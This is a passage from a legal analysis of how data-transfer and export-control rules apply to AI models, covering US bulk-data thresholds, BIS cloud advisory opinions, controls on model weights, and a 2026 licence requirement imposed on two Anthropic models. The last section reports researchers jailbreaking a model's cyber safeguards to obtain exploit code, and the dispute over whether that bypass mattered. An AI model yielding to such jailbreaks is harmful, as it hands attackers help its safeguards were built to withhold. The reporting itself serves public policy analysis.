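Most of the restrictions apply only to bulk data. To determine whether data is bulk, a company counts the people or devices covered by its dealings with the same foreign party over the previous 12 months.

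| Kind of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other human 'omic data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

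If a dataset combines several kinds of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies. The program covers data even if it is anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted. Some government-related data, such as precise locations within listed sensitive sites, is covered in any amount.

The rule applies to access by "covered persons". These include companies based in one of the six countries, foreign companies at least half owned by such companies or by those countries' governments, and the foreign employees and contractors of all of these. Foreign individuals who live mainly in one of the six countries are also covered. Citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. A Russian citizen who lives in Germany and works for a German company is not covered, and a Chinese citizen in the US counts as a US person. The deemed export rule, by contrast, can treat a release to that Chinese citizen as an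 export to China.

The program prohibits selling or licensing bulk data to covered persons, and it prohibits nearly all arrangements that give them access to bulk genomic and similar data. It restricts vendor, employment and investment agreements involving other bulk data, so a US company may enter into them only if it meets set security requirements. One official example of a restricted vendor agreement is an American medical facility hiring a company headquartered in one of the six countries for IT services that involve access to patients' records. The same restriction would presumably apply to a US hospital that sent the records of 20,000 patients to a model run by a Chinese company.

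The program differs greatly from European transfer rules in how it treats employees. eCFR's *§ 202.217 Employment agreement* gives the example of a US financial company that wants to hire a data scientist who lives in one of the six countries to develop an AI assistant. She would have administrator rights over bulk customer financial data, so her employment is restricted. Under the EDPB's guidelines, she would count as part of her employer, so there would be no transfer. The American rule treats her separately from her employer, since she is the one a foreign intelligence service would approach.

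### Security measures and exemptions

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out the security requirements in *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions*. A company must meet every requirement for its organisation and systems, but it has some choice among measures for the data itself. It can send less data, mask or encrypt the data, use techniques that compute results without revealing individual records, or deny the covered person access.

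The security measures have to stop covered persons from getting data in a usable form. A support engineer in Beijing could therefore work on the system but could not ordinarily read the customers' records. A company cannot avoid the program by encrypting everything first, because the Justice Department ignores the security measures when deciding whether an agreement involves access. The agreement remains restricted, and the company still has to keep records and arrange audits.

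An exemption for corporate groups lets a US company give a subsidiary in China access to bulk data if this is an ordinary part of administrative work. The list of such work includes customer support but not research and development. In one example, the exemption does not apply to a company that sends financial data to a subsidiary in one of the six countries to develop software. A provider would therefore need to separate staff who answer customers' questions from those who use the same conversations to improve the model.

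The program is also weaker than EU law when the data passes through a third country. In an official example, a US company stores genomic data with a foreign cloud company that is not a covered person, and the cloud company hires people in one of the six countries to manage the database. The program does not prohibit or restrict either agreement if the US company did not direct the hiring or arrange it to evade the rules. Under the GDPR, such onward access would need its own legal basis.

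### A chatbot trained on health data

In one official example, the US subsidiary of a company headquartered in one of the six countries trains a chatbot on bulk health data about Americans. Reproducing the data isn't the chatbot's main purpose, but it can do so in response to queries. The subsidiary sells subscriptions to the chatbot worldwide, including to its parent company.

Selling these subscriptions to covered persons is prohibited. According to the Justice Department, a licence to use a chatbot does not necessarily involve access to the training data, but in this case the subsidiary knew or should have known that customers could use the chatbot to get that data. The prohibition applies even though the licence does not mention the data and the weights never leave the US.

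The EDPB also asks whether someone could extract personal data through queries, but it does so to decide whether a model is anonymous. The Justice Department goes further and treats the sale of an account as a sale of access to the training data. That seems reasonable for a model known to repeat the private medical files it was trained on. The example is less persuasive for a general-purpose model, because the program excludes data lawfully available in widely distributed media, including unrestricted public sources. The examples also do not change the text of the rules, so a court would still have to apply the definitions to the facts.

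In a second example, an American gambling company has trained an algorithm on customers' identifiers, which the algorithm may reveal. The US subsidiary of a company headquartered in one of the six countries licenses the algorithm and passes it to its parent so that the parent can extract the identifiers. This is a prohibited evasion. A developer that has further trained a model on customer records should therefore check what the model can reproduce before selling access to it or a copy of it.

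### A security rule that works like a transfer rule

FTI Consulting's *The DOJ's Data Security Program* (2025) describes the program as effectively creating export controls for sensitive data. The program also resembles Chapter V of the GDPR. Both require a company to find out who abroad can see its data, even if the data stays on a domestic server, and both allow some access only with safeguards.

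Under the GDPR, however, a person's explicit consent can sometimes justify transferring their data. The American program has no exemption for consent because it protects the country against espionage and blackmail. That purpose also explains its thresholds. A single patient's file matters a great deal to the patient but usually little to national security, whereas 20,000 files might include a soldier with a gambling debt or an official with an undisclosed illness.

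### One engineer, six answers

The table compares the definitions. The EU row reflects the EDPB's guidelines.

| Jurisdiction | Does viewing count? | Must the recipient be a separate legal entity? | Does unused access count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | Probably, if a particular company has working access |
| UK | Yes | Yes | No, but a transfer tool must already be in place |
| China | Yes | The guide does not require it | Yes, on a literal reading |
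| South Korea | Yes | The statute does not say | Unclear |
| Japan | Yes, if the recipient is meant to handle the data | Yes | Not if the contract and access controls keep the provider out |
| US program | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose a hospital employs a support engineer who lives abroad. She opens one patient's record to fix a fault and saves nothing, but her account lets her open the records of 20,000 patients.

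When an employee views her hospital's data from another country, this is not a transfer if the hospital is in the EU or the UK, because she is part of the hospital. For much the same reason, a Japanese hospital has not provided the data to a third party. South Korea's statute clearly covers viewing, but it is uncertain whether it covers viewing by a hospital's own employee.

If a Chinese hospital gives someone abroad access to more than 10,000 people's medical records and she opens one, the hospital appears to be making an outbound transfer. If the Cyberspace Administration of China counts only the record she opened, a standard contract or certification could be enough. If it counts every record she can open, the hospital has exceeded the limit of 10,000 people for sensitive information and needs a security assessment.

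The program restricts an American hospital's employment of a remote employee who lives in China if her account gives her access to the health data of more than 10,000 people. It does not apply to an employee who lives in India and has no ties to the six countries.

Now suppose she does the same work for a separate support company in the country where she lives. Under European, British and Japanese rules, the answer changes and the hospital needs a legal basis for her access. The South Korean answer becomes a clear yes, while the Chinese and American answers stay the same.

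## Is giving a foreign user access to a model an export?

A US company that copies a model's weights to Germany is exporting them. If it keeps the weights in the US and a German customer sends prompts to the model, the company has generally not exported the model, based on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats cloud software. BIS formed that view between 2009 and 2014, years before companies sold access to large language models. The view follows from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which define an export by what someone sends or reveals, rather than by what a foreign user can accomplish with the item.

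### Items, exports and releases

The EAR cover commodities, software and technology. Technology means information needed to develop, make, use or repair an item, such as the recipe for a heat-resistant coating. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information that does not fit this definition is outside the rules. The Dutch insurer's claims are an example of such information.

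All items in the US, and all US-origin items elsewhere, are subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. The rules also cover some foreign-made items because they contain enough controlled US content or were made with certain US technology or software. The EAR exclude published information and software.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on its entry on the Commerce Control List, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS labels unlisted items EAR99. These usually need no licence unless they are going to an embargoed country or a restricted customer, or are intended for a prohibited use.

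BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* begins its definition with "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", so emailing a file abroad counts as an export. The EAR also regulate what happens to an item after it leaves the US, and some disclosures to foreign people inside the country.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Someone sends an item out of the US | The US parent copies weights to Frankfurt |
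| Reexport | Someone sends an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The Irish subsidiary copies the weights from Frankfurt to India |
| In-country transfer | The end user or end use changes within one foreign country | The subsidiary gives a copy to another company in Germany |
| Deemed export | Someone in the US releases technology or source code to a foreign person there | An engineer in California shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague |
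| Deemed reexport | Someone abroad releases technology or source code to a person from a third country | An engineer in Frankfurt shows the same design to an Indian colleague |

A deemed export counts as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a machine runs.

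Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a foreign person's inspection of an item is a release only if it "reveals" controlled technology or source code. A visitor who walks past a rack of servers probably learns nothing about how to make them. A conversation or an exchange of documents can also be a release, in the US or abroad.

### Encrypted files and passwords

Since 2016 the EAR have excluded some encrypted files from the definition of an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) lists the conditions. The technology or software must be unclassified and encrypted end to end, the encryption must meet a US government standard or be equally effective, and the owner must not intentionally store the file in a Country Group D:5 country. End-to-end encryption here means the file stays unreadable between the sender and the intended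 recipient, and nobody else gets the means to decrypt it.

A company can keep an encrypted backup of controlled designs on a German server without exporting them. It exports them when it gives someone abroad, or a foreign person in the US, the means to read the file. Under the EAR, this is "access information", which includes passwords, decryption keys and the file's location. Sharing it requires the same authorisation as sharing the file, if the person sharing it knows that an unauthorised release will result.

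This exclusion is of limited use for hosted models. The US parent could store encrypted weights in Frankfurt and keep the keys at home, but the machines there have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Once the Irish subsidiary can decrypt the weights, it has received them.

Customers may also export technology through their prompts. An American manufacturer that pastes controlled drawings into a prompt for a model hosted abroad may have exported technology, because the provider has to decrypt the drawings.

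### Three letters on cloud computing

BIS explained how it applies these definitions to remote computing in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering particular inquiries. The first, from January 2009, was about companies that rent out computing capacity over the internet (BIS, 2009). BIS said the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider also sent the customer controlled software, or instructions that were not public, the usual rules would apply to those.

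The inquirer also asked who exports the results when a foreign customer runs a program on American machines and downloads the output. BIS said it was not the provider, because the customer gets the main benefit of sending the data abroad. It added that the customer couldn't be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the US, but it did not say in the letter who the exporter was.

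Since the service was not subject to the EAR, providers did not have to ask about customers' nationality. But BIS said that a US person still needs a licence for any service they know will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons activities, even if the service involves no controlled item. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the service will assist them. BIS also noted that Treasury sanctions might separately require a licence to serve customers in some countries.

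Under the 2009 letter, some remote use was still subject to export law. At the time, an exception let companies export powerful computers without a licence, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS said this condition still applied when a cloud company owned the computer, but not when a cloud service spread work over many machines and nobody could tell which one a customer was using.

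The second letter, from January 2011, concerned cloud companies' staff. While monitoring the network, a foreign administrator in the US might see controlled designs that a customer had stored on the cloud system. BIS reasoned that this was not a deemed export by the cloud company, because the company was not the exporter of its customers' data.

Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that a person can make a deemed export without being an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the rule uses the word "deemed". This seems right, because the rule exists for cases in which nothing leaves the country, so it is odd to excuse the cloud company on the ground that it sent nothing abroad. The blog also noted that BIS had not addressed a customer's liability for choosing a cloud service whose foreign staff could read the customer's designs.

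The third letter, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the most relevant to hosted models. It addresses software that customers use entirely on the provider's server, without downloading it. BIS described the foreign customer as sending data to the cloud for processing and getting processed data back, which is also a fair description of a prompt and its answer. BIS concluded that "there is no export of software", though there might be an export of technology.

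The encryption software would have needed a licence for export to some foreign governments, but those governments could use it on an American server without one. BIS treated sending a copy to be installed on a server abroad as an export, which an existing exception allowed for non-government recipients in most countries. It did not consider a foreign government's later remote use of that copy a reexport.

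### Why industry treated remote use as outside the EAR

Together, the letters covered most of what a cloud business does. A company could rent out machines, employ foreign administrators and let foreigners use its software without BIS regarding it as exporting the machines, its customers' data or the software. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, wrote that the third letter completed the explanation of how such companies could serve foreign customers without an export authorisation. Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 letter with letting the industry grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat each customer interaction as a possible export.

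National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) was more cautious and warned that providers could still export something unwittingly. The letters also have limited authority. Each depends on the facts in the inquiry, and under the EAR nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the regulations. The letters contain little about customers' duties and do not interpret other agencies' rules, such as the State Department's separate regulations on military items. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that BIS was then the only main US export agency to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing.

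Hosting a model also differs from the service in the 2009 letter, whose provider rented out machines and could not see what its customers ran on them. An AI company supplies the program as well, and often checks the prompts. The 2014 letter better supports the AI company's position because it covers a provider's own software.

The 2014 letter is also open to a more basic objection. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observed that a foreign customer uses Photoshop, the image-editing program, in the same way on a distant server as on a local hard drive. A control meant to deny someone an ability achieves little when that person can rent the ability by the hour.

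The reply is that the provider keeps control of an account but not of a copy, and this matters more for an AI model than for Photoshop. This reply is only partial, because a customer who gets one dangerous answer through an account doesn't need the weights. Changing the rule for remote use in general may require Congress to act. A bill to give BIS the power to change it passed the House in January 2026, but WilmerHale noted in November that it had not become law.

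### The 2025 control on closed weights

BIS came closest to a general control on AI models in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the Commerce Control List under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. Closed models are those whose developers do not publish the weights, and the entry covered those trained with 10^26 or more computational operations.

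BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Other developers can often read about a model's basic design or work it out, but they need huge numbers of advanced chips to train weights of their own. Someone who steals the weights skips that training and can immediately copy them and send them anywhere.

The rule required a licence to send these weights to any country, with exceptions. One exception covered companies in 18 partner countries and territories, including Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, as long as the company and its ultimate parent were headquartered in one of those places or in the US. So the US parent in the insurer's example could probably have sent its weights to the Irish subsidiary's machines in Frankfurt without a licence.

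Several features determined which models the entry covered:

- **Published weights.** BIS required no licence for weights that a developer had published, however much computing power had gone into them. This followed its usual treatment of published information. The result was that the most freely available copies had the least regulation, but a licence would have achieved little once anyone could download the file.
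- **Fine-tuned models.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on narrower material. A company that adapted a published model in private did not create controlled weights unless the further training was itself substantial. Fine-tuning a closed model that was already above the threshold did not take it out of the control.
- **Models trained abroad.** The rule reached some weights that had never been in the US, if a developer had trained them on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR. BIS did this through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to things that people make abroad with American technology.

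BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also added foreign customers training their own models on rented American machines to its list of "red flags", the warning signs that should make a company look more closely at a transaction. Under the 2009 letter, renting out the machines was not an export, but sending the finished weights to the customer would be.

BIS imposed no new restrictions on using models through applications and APIs, the interfaces through which other software sends prompts. It said that basing its strategy on the physical location of weights and chips would let people everywhere keep using even the most advanced models. Yet some of the dangers BIS gave as reasons for the rule, such as help for non-experts in making chemical or biological weapons, can also arise through remote access. The rule makes more sense as a way to keep models where their developers could still supervise their use.

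The threshold was simple to state, but it measured the number of operations used to train a model, not how dangerous the model was. A developer with better methods could train a more capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. The first deadline was 15 May 2025, and two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Pillsbury explained that the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations in the meantime. BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the government never enforced it. The 2026 rule is mainly about rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it removed ECCN 4E091, and Holland & Knight's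 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that it removed the provision on weights trained abroad.

### Controls on weights that remain

With ECCN 4E091 gone, the Commerce Control List has no entry for AI weights in general. Unpublished weights in the US still appear to be subject to the EAR, and most would presumably be EAR99. A developer could send EAR99 weights to Germany without a licence, but not to an embargoed country, a company on a US restricted list or a customer it knows will use them for certain weapons. A model built for a controlled purpose might fall under another entry. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

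It is less clear what kind of item weights are. The E in 4E091, the control list entry for weights, stands for technology, so BIS was treating weights as information. But when BIS explained the rule, it described AI models as software programs. The difference matters for foreign staff in the US. If weights are technology, an American developer makes a deemed export when it lets an engineer from India examine them in a way that reveals that technology. If they are software, they look more like object code than source code, and the deemed export rule does not cover object code. While the weights are EAR99, the answer would rarely affect whether the engineer needs a licence, but it would matter a great deal if BIS put them back on the control list.

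### Outputs as controlled technology

A model's answer can contain technology, and it goes to the user even if the model stays where it is. Suppose an engineer abroad asks a model in the US how to manufacture a part for a jet engine, and the model gives a workable process that nobody has published. If the control list covers that process, the answer looks like an export of technology. The definition of technology depends on the content of the information and does not require a human author. This reading is consistent with BIS's 2014 statement that remote use of software might involve an export of technology.

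The provider could respond that models learn largely from public text and that the EAR exclude published information. This argument is strong when the model repeats a textbook. It is weaker when the model combines details from many papers into a process that none of them describes, because the process itself may not be public. The model may also give incorrect instructions. If they do not produce a working part, they are hard to describe as information needed to make one, but the provider may be unable to tell whether they work without trying them.

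The 2009 letter, under which a provider is not the exporter of results that a customer downloads, concerned different facts. Those results came from the customer's own data, processed by a program the provider could not see. Here the provider's model has produced the information, and the provider has sent it. Not knowing the content would not be a full defence either, because BIS can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules.

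The theory is strongest when a model passes on technology that already exists. An American engine maker might connect a hosted model to its design files and let an employee abroad ask it questions. If the model copies a controlled measurement from a drawing into its answer, the employee has received the same technology as if a colleague had emailed the drawing. The engine maker seems the natural party to hold responsible because it connected the files and gave the employee access.

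If the model runs in Frankfurt, its answer originates in Germany, and the first question is whether that answer is subject to the EAR. Foreign technology that contains controlled American technology is generally exempt if the American share is no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations. A company has to file a one-time report with BIS before relying on this exemption. For certain sensitive technology, including some for gas turbine engines, any American share makes the foreign technology subject to the EAR. These percentages suit a manual assembled from identifiable documents, but it is hard to see how anyone would calculate the American share of an answer that a model generated from billions of weights.

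An individual output can be controlled technology, but most outputs contain nothing on the control list, so this is a poor reason to treat every foreign account as an export. A provider can reduce the risk by blocking requests about sensitive manufacturing processes, and a customer can keep controlled files away from models that its foreign staff use.

### Access that nobody has used

BIS holds that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The word "reveals" in the definition supports this, because an unopened file reveals nothing. If the Irish subsidiary gives the contractor in India an account on Monday and the contractor first opens a controlled design on Friday, the release occurs on Friday. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the transfer of any personal data accessible through the account probably occurs on Monday.

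American law is stricter than this comparison suggests. If the subsidiary gives the contractor a password knowing that the job involves reading the design, it needs any required authorisation before it hands the password over. Sending an unencrypted design from the US to a foreign server is also an export, even if nobody ever opens the file. A company can rely on the idea of potential access mainly when a person has broad permissions that they have no reason to use, such as an administrator who could open any folder on a system. It would want access logs to show that the person never used those permissions.

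The two laws also treat employees differently. The EAR have no general exception like the one that covers George, the Polish company's employee, under the EDPB's guidelines. Under the EAR, an employee is a separate person with a nationality and a location, so a company can make a deemed export to an employee in its own office.

### The insurer's example under the EAR

The table applies these rules to the Dutch insurer's case. It shows whether an export or similar act takes place, not whether anyone needs a licence for it.

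| Act | Regulated act under the EAR? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The US parent copies the weights to Frankfurt | Yes, an export | The weights leave the US |
| The claims handler in the Netherlands queries the model | No | She receives no software, and a summary of a car accident is not technology |
| An engineer in the US opens a log of claims | No | The log comes into the US, and the claims are not technology |
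| The contractor in India opens the same log | No | The claims are not technology |
| The contractor opens unpublished US source code to repair the service | Yes, an export or a reexport | Viewing the code reveals it; the type of act depends on where the code was |
| An Indian citizen on a work visa studies the parent's unpublished chip designs in California | Yes, a deemed export to India | The designs are technology |

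The GDPR and the EAR overlap little, as the example of the contractor in India shows. Opening the log is a transfer under the GDPR but is irrelevant under the EAR. If the contractor opens source code that contains no personal data, only the EAR is relevant. A single support session may involve both kinds of access.

The claims handler's query is the easiest case because of what she asked for. Her position would change if BIS had required a licence for foreign access to that model, or if the answer contained controlled technology.

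### The EU Dual-Use Regulation

The EU's own export controls apply to the machines in Frankfurt. Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation, covers items with both civilian and military uses. Under it, an export includes sending listed software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU's customs territory, or "making available in an electronic form" such software or technology to people or companies outside that territory.

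This wording is closer to the EDPB's test for personal data than to BIS's idea of a release. If the Irish subsidiary gives the contractor in India an account that can download listed technology, the subsidiary has arguably made the technology available before the contractor logs in. The definition covers both individuals and companies, so on a literal reading George could also be a recipient if his employer gave him access to listed technology while he was outside the EU.

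It is debatable whether the wording covers queries. A customer in Mexico who uses a model in Frankfurt can use its functions, so the provider has arguably made the software available to that customer. But the phrase extends a definition about transmitting software and technology, which suggests that the recipient must be able to obtain the item itself, and a customer who only sends queries cannot obtain the weights. This narrower reading would match BIS's 2014 letter, but the letter does not bind the EU's national licensing authorities.

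The Dutch insurer does not face this question because the Netherlands and Germany are both inside the EU customs territory, but its provider might. If the Irish subsidiary copied the weights from Frankfurt to a data centre in India, the transfer would be a reexport under US law. It would also be an export under EU law if the weights were listed or fell under the regulation's rules on certain military and weapons uses. Permission from one authority would not replace permission from the other.

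## What happened when the US required a licence for two Anthropic models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, and in letters from 2009 to 2014 BIS had treated remote use of software as generally not an export. Commerce lifted the requirement after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

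### From launch to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme.

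On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

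At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement applied to exports, reexports and transfers of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating the requirement.

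Under this wording, both a user's location and their nationality or residency status matter. If answering a prompt is an export, Fable's answers to an American in Paris went to a foreign destination, and its answers to an Indian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office went to a foreign person, unless she had permanent residency. The letter took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's other models stayed online.

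Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let some American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
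| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic restored access |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Some sites, including TechSpot, wrongly reported that Fable had returned on 18 June with nationality checks. Fable returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's timeline. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives mentioned the model's "continued unavailability" in a letter to Lutnick (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). On 27 June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide and had only just won approval to restore some access to Mythos. The mistake may have come from Anthropic's privacy policy. According to Mondaq's *License To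 Model* (2026), the company changed the policy during the suspension to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality.

### The dispute over the safeguards

David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's case in a post on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way to make a model do something its safeguards should prevent. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. A senior White House official told Politico, in remarks reproduced by IAPP, that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

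Officials were also worried about China. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported further concerns that an organisation had already gained access to Mythos and that China might copy the model through distillation. The government reportedly had in mind a South Korean telecommunications company it considered too close to China.

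An export control fits the concern about China better than the concern about the jailbreak. If a customer is passing access to a foreign government, it makes sense to restrict who the customers are. But a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, whom a rule about foreign persons would not cover.

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic believed that no provider could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would therefore stop nearly all new model releases.

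After two weeks of reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

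Anthropic's reply is strong on the reported bypass, which gave attackers nothing new if older models could do everything in the report. It is less reassuring about other possible bypasses, because the model behind Fable could do far more than the researchers had obtained, and a company that missed one bypass might have missed a worse one. An administration official made a related point when he told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. He was comparing the models' full abilities, whereas Anthropic was comparing what the bypass had unlocked.

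The government needed evidence about the safeguards as a whole to act on that wider worry. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### The emerging technology statute

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 statute behind the EAR, lets Commerce control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, concerns foreign military intelligence.

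At first sight, section 4817 fits the licence requirement well. It expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", and doesn't limit them to a fixed list of countries. The Secretary must consider which countries already face restrictions and who might use the technology, but nothing in the section rules out a worldwide requirement. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had not used this power before.

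But an earlier subsection of the U.S. Code lets Commerce use the power only on technology that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American developers and whether controls would work. The process must also include a public comment period. Fable and Mythos had been out for three days, so the process can hardly have identified them by name.

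Commerce could argue that an earlier round had identified a broader category of AI that includes both models. It could also argue that it needs interim controls because public comment takes time. The text weighs against the second argument, since interim controls, like permanent ones, apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)".

Section 4817(b)(4) also bars Commerce from using this power on anything described in a provision of sanctions law that protects "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this protection as a limit on sanctions that the EAR lack, which may be true of the EAR in general but is not true of emerging technology controls. If Fable or its answers are informational materials, Commerce cannot use this power to restrict them. It is far from clear whether they are, because a model that writes text to order is partly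 like a book and partly like a machine.

### Is a model "technology"?

Section 4817 covers only technology, so Commerce can rely on it only if the models count as technology. Section 744.22 covers any item subject to the EAR, including software, so that classification matters less there.

Under the EAR, "technology" must be information necessary for developing, producing or using some item, and Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, points out that the letter did not identify such an item for Fable or Mythos. The firm adds that Commerce had previously regarded a model's weights or source code, not the model itself, as the thing to control. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with AI in mind.

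Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the weights the best fit for export controls and calls them the technology item itself. They are arguably information necessary for using the software, which needs them to run, though they are more like the finished product than instructions for making it. Even if Commerce is right about the weights, controlling them would do little to restrict ordinary customers, who never receive them. The control would mainly affect foreign employees who handle the weights. Rozenshtein notes that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

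Commerce did not rely on the Biden administration's unenforced control list entry for weights, which was still in the regulations in June 2026.

### Is an answered query a "release"?

The deemed export rule applies to a foreign person inside the US only if there is a release. BIS does not count potential access as a release, and it has said that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count either. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code, so Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat a reply as a release of the model.

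For a user abroad, Commerce could instead rely on the part of the definition that covers transmissions out of the US. However, only the answer leaves the country, not the model. Some answers might themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein finds this theory arguable, but the letter was about the two models, and Lutnick did not limit it to dangerous answers.

Commerce might also argue that access amounts to a release because of distillation. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers extract abilities from its models through systematic queries. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled person can, with difficulty, work back from object code to source code. Distillation also takes a very large number of queries, so it is a reason to restrict customers who send that many, but not to cut off someone who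 asks for help with a spreadsheet.

A broad reading of "release" could also create a problem for Commerce, because the EAR exclude published software. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could plausibly rely on that exclusion. Normally the argument would fail because Anthropic keeps the weights secret. But if opening an account releases the model, then Anthropic released Fable to the general public on 9 June, and Commerce would have to explain why that was not publication. The problem does not arise for Mythos, because only selected partners had access to it.

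Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the House's January vote to give BIS power over remote access as a sign that BIS lacked that power. This is useful but inconclusive evidence, because one chamber's vote on a bill does not determine what existing law means.

### Can a rule about military intelligence apply worldwide?

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in particular countries. BIS's version of the section, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as the countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's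 GRU.

There is a reasonable argument for applying the rule outside those countries, because it covers "diversion", which often starts with a sale to someone harmless. The GRU would be unlikely to open an account in its own name, and it could use an account in the Netherlands just as well as one in Moscow. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for finding a risk.

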